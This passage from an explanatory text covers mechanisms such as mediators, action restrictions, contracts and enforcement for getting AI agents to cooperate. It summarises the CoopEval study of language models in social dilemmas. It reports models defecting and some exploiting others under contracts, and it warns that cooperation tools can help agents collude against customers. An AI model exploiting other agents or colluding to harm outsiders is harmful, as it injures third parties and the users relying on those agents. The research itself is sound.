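Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and if B delegates too, A gets 2 instead of −5, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because if B defects, A gets −5 whether it delegates or defects.

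Navigation services are a possible application. Drivers who follow the same service let it choose their routes, so it could coordinate them. It would have no control over drivers who choose their own routes.

A mediator without money can only choose among the outcomes already possible in the game. It could not persuade Mary to swap her wine for Bob's glass, because the swap would leave her 2 worse off. With a contract, Mary could agree to the swap, because Bob gains 9 from it and can pay her part of that gain. If he pays her 5, he ends up 4 better off and she ends up 3 better off.

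### Blocking actions

A platform can also make defection impossible. If the shared warehouse releases a robot's next tool only when the previous one is back in its place, the robot can't drop a tool and carry on working. In the running game, a platform that blocks defection leaves each agent to choose between cooperating and staying out, so both cooperate and get 2.

Michael Oesterle studied this approach in his doctoral thesis. In *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* (2023), he and Guni Sharon presented an algorithm that looks for the restriction with the best equilibrium, provided the same restriction applies to every agent. The platform needs no money and does not have to identify offenders afterwards.

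Restrictions can also correct the mistakes of well-meaning agents. In Brown's example with three roads, altruistic cars did harm by taking a slow detour on Road 1. If the city closes Road 1, they stay on Road 2, the human drivers stay on Road 3, and the average delay falls from 1.5 back to 1.

However, a restriction that benefits the agents may hurt people outside the system. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If a platform caps output at 3 units per firm, the price rises from 4 to 6 and each firm earns 18. The firms gain 4 in total, but their customers lose 14. The cap therefore raises welfare if the welfare function counts only the agents. Tewolde and colleagues warn more generally that methods for helping agents cooperate can also help them collude.

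A platform can block only what it can recognise, so a rule against leaving tools on the floor, which a sensor can detect, is easier to enforce than a rule against careless work. A rigid rule also stops agents from breaking it in the rare cases where they should, such as when a robot has to drop a tool to avoid hitting someone.

### A comparison using language models

CoopEval, the study by Tewolde and colleagues, compared several of these methods on the same agents. The six contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without reasoning. The researchers told each of them to maximise its own points. They played four games:

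- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- **Public goods:** Each of three players keeps 1 unit or contributes it to a pot that grows by half.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2.
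- **Trust:** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does.

The models played each game in a single round and under five changes to the rules. Under repetition, the same players met repeatedly, with δ at 0.8. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners. In the last two variants, the models proposed mediators or contracts, voted on the proposals, and played under the winning one.

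Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediators and contracts can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, and that repetition and the fuller reputation system can too if δ is high enough. They proved a slightly weaker result for the simpler reputation system. The models did much better under some rules than others. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

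| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
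| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the single round, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often: about half the time in three of the four games.

Contracts came first overall mainly because of the public goods game, where retaliating against a free rider also hurts the third player. But the ranking depends on the game. In the trust game, repetition did better than either contracts or mediators.

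Reputation did badly partly because the models misused the information. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. They often mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in their written reasoning. Average welfare was also lower with the fuller history.

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that earn more. In a single round, this selection favoured defectors, as in the market described earlier. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it raised welfare almost to the maximum, because the models that earned most were good at cooperating. GPT-4o lost users because it sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable", even when it recognised that another choice was better.

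Contracts also let some models gain at others' expense. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated. Full cooperation maximises the players' total payoff in these games, so the excess must have come out of other models' payoffs. In the public goods game, Claude averaged less under contracts than it would have if everyone had defected.

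In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only half to two-thirds of the time. One such proposal was often enough, because the whole group then voted on it. But contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. In a stag hunt added as a check, contracts were the only method that failed to get GPT-4o and the Qwen model to hunt together reliably.

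The researchers ran each combination of players, game and rule only three times, and they caution that individual results may not be statistically significant. The games had at most four actions, and the software enforced every contract perfectly. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The instruction to maximise points also removed any reason to cooperate out of goodwill. That makes the experiment a fair test of rules for self-interested agents, but real users may give their agents more considerate or more aggressive instructions.

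### When cooperation costs more than it is worth

Agents under a contract pay each other, but a public institution or platform may have to reward cooperation from its own budget. Researchers have usually looked for the cheapest reward that achieves a given level of cooperation. That reward does not always maximise welfare, which also depends on how much money the scheme wastes.

Suppose half of what the institution spends in the running game goes on administration. To make both agents cooperate, it has to give each 8, which costs 32. The agents end up with 20 between them, so welfare after costs is −12. This is worse than the −10 they would get if the institution did nothing.

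A reward just above 5 is enough to make one agent cooperate while the other defects. The reward costs 10 and the agents end up with 5 between them, so welfare after costs is −5. With this much waste, the best policy is to accept one defector. Paying for full cooperation is best only if at least 73 per cent of the money reaches the agents.

*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a donation game where agents copy others that earn more and an institution rewards each cooperator. If the whole reward reached the cooperators and agents were quick enough to copy success, the welfare-maximising reward was also the cheapest within the range where rewards worked well. If cooperators valued the reward at more than it cost, welfare kept rising with spending, so maximising welfare conflicted with minimising cost.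 That conflict has little to do with cooperation, because an institution that creates 1.5 units of benefit for every unit it spends can keep raising welfare by spending more even if everyone already cooperates.

They also simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, where each agent played only with its neighbours. Among rewards that produced similar levels of cooperation, the cheapest often did not produce the highest welfare.

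Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, added fines. They proved that the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels a defector's advantage. An institution that has to meet a target for cooperation may therefore have to spend more than is good for welfare. The best fine was often zero, but it was above zero in an example where the benefit of cooperating was 25 times its cost.

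In this model, rewards nearly always produced higher welfare than equally efficient fines. With 100 agents, rewards do better as long as at least 9 per cent of the institution's spending reaches its target. The model probably underrates fines, for two reasons. First, it treats the money from fines as lost, whereas a contract can give it to the agent harmed by the defection. Second, the calculation covers only periods when the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so it leaves out the time when everyone cooperates, when fines cost nothing and rewards cost the most.

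### Enforcement

In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, agents cannot break a contract, because the software changes their rewards directly. In an open system, somebody has to observe what the agents did, decide whether it was a defection, and collect the payment.

Mistakes make the necessary penalty larger. If the enforcer detects a defection with probability *p* and wrongly penalises a cooperator with probability *e*, cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting if

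2 − *et* > 10 − *pt*, which means *t* > 8/(*p* − *e*)

The penalty has to exceed 8 with perfect detection, 16 if the enforcer misses half of all defections, and 20 if the enforcer also penalises one cooperator in ten. No penalty works if the enforcer is as likely to penalise cooperators as defectors.

A defector may be unable to pay such a penalty, or may disappear before paying. The platform can collect a deposit from each agent before play begins, but a deposit has the same drawback as an entry fee for newcomers. Peer punishment needs no enforcer, but agents then give up some of their own payoff to punish others.

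The enforcer may also have goals of its own. A retailer that sets the rules for shopping agents on its site can block fraud, but it can also block price comparisons. Agents that delegate to a mediator have to trust its operator to play the strategy it announced. A designer that wants high total welfare may therefore have to persuade the agents' principals that it will not use the rules for its own benefit.

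### Voluntary participation and private information

Even a perfectly enforced rule fails if agents leave because of it. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can move money between agents but not add any, and must leave no agent worse off than before.

These conditions need not stop a regulator that wants the highest sum of payoffs, because an outcome with a higher total leaves enough money to compensate every agent that loses. But a regulator that gives some agents more weight than others may prefer an outcome with a lower total, which may not leave enough money to compensate the agents that lose.

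Suppose agents in the running game can stay out and get 0, and the regulator counts A's payoff twice. Mutual cooperation scores 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. If A exploits B, the score is 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, so the regulator prefers exploitation. But A then has to pay B 10 to keep it from leaving, which leaves both with 0 instead of the 2 each they would have got from mutual cooperation. Yan and colleagues found a similar paradox in their numerical examples, where giving priority to one agent could make it impossible for anyone to benefit.

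If each agent could get 1 by staying out, the regulator couldn't achieve its preferred outcome, exploitation, because the two agents would need a total of at least 2 and exploitation gives them 0. It would have to settle for mutual cooperation. This difficulty arises because Yan and colleagues' regulator scores payoffs before any transfers. A regulator that scored payoffs after transfers could choose mutual cooperation and then transfer money from B to A.

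All these calculations assume that the regulator knows the agents' payoffs, which are private in an open system. For example, only a shopping agent knows how much its customer would pay for a television, and only the merchant's agent knows the lowest price the merchant would accept.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), proved that no rule can solve this problem completely. Suppose one buyer and one seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit them. No rule for trading can then meet all three of these conditions:

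- The trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Both sides take part voluntarily.
- Nobody outside the trade has to subsidise it.

For example, suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Under a subsidised rule, the buyer could pay the valuation the seller states, and the seller could receive the valuation the buyer states. Neither has a reason to lie, because an agent's own statement does not affect the price it pays or receives. They therefore trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. But if the buyer values the item at 70 and the seller at 40, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and someone else has to supply the missing 30. The subsidy always equals the entire gain from the trade.

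Without a subsidy, the buyer and seller might trade at the midpoint between their stated valuations. This gives the buyer a reason to understate its valuation and the seller a reason to overstate its own. In the best-known equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. The probability of a trade falls from 50 to 28 per cent, but the lost trades are the least valuable, so the pair still achieves 84 per cent of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary rule without a subsidy does better on average in this example.

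The theorem does not apply when both sides know that a trade would benefit them, because a fixed price between their valuations is enough. The loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join a market, since each has less influence on the price.
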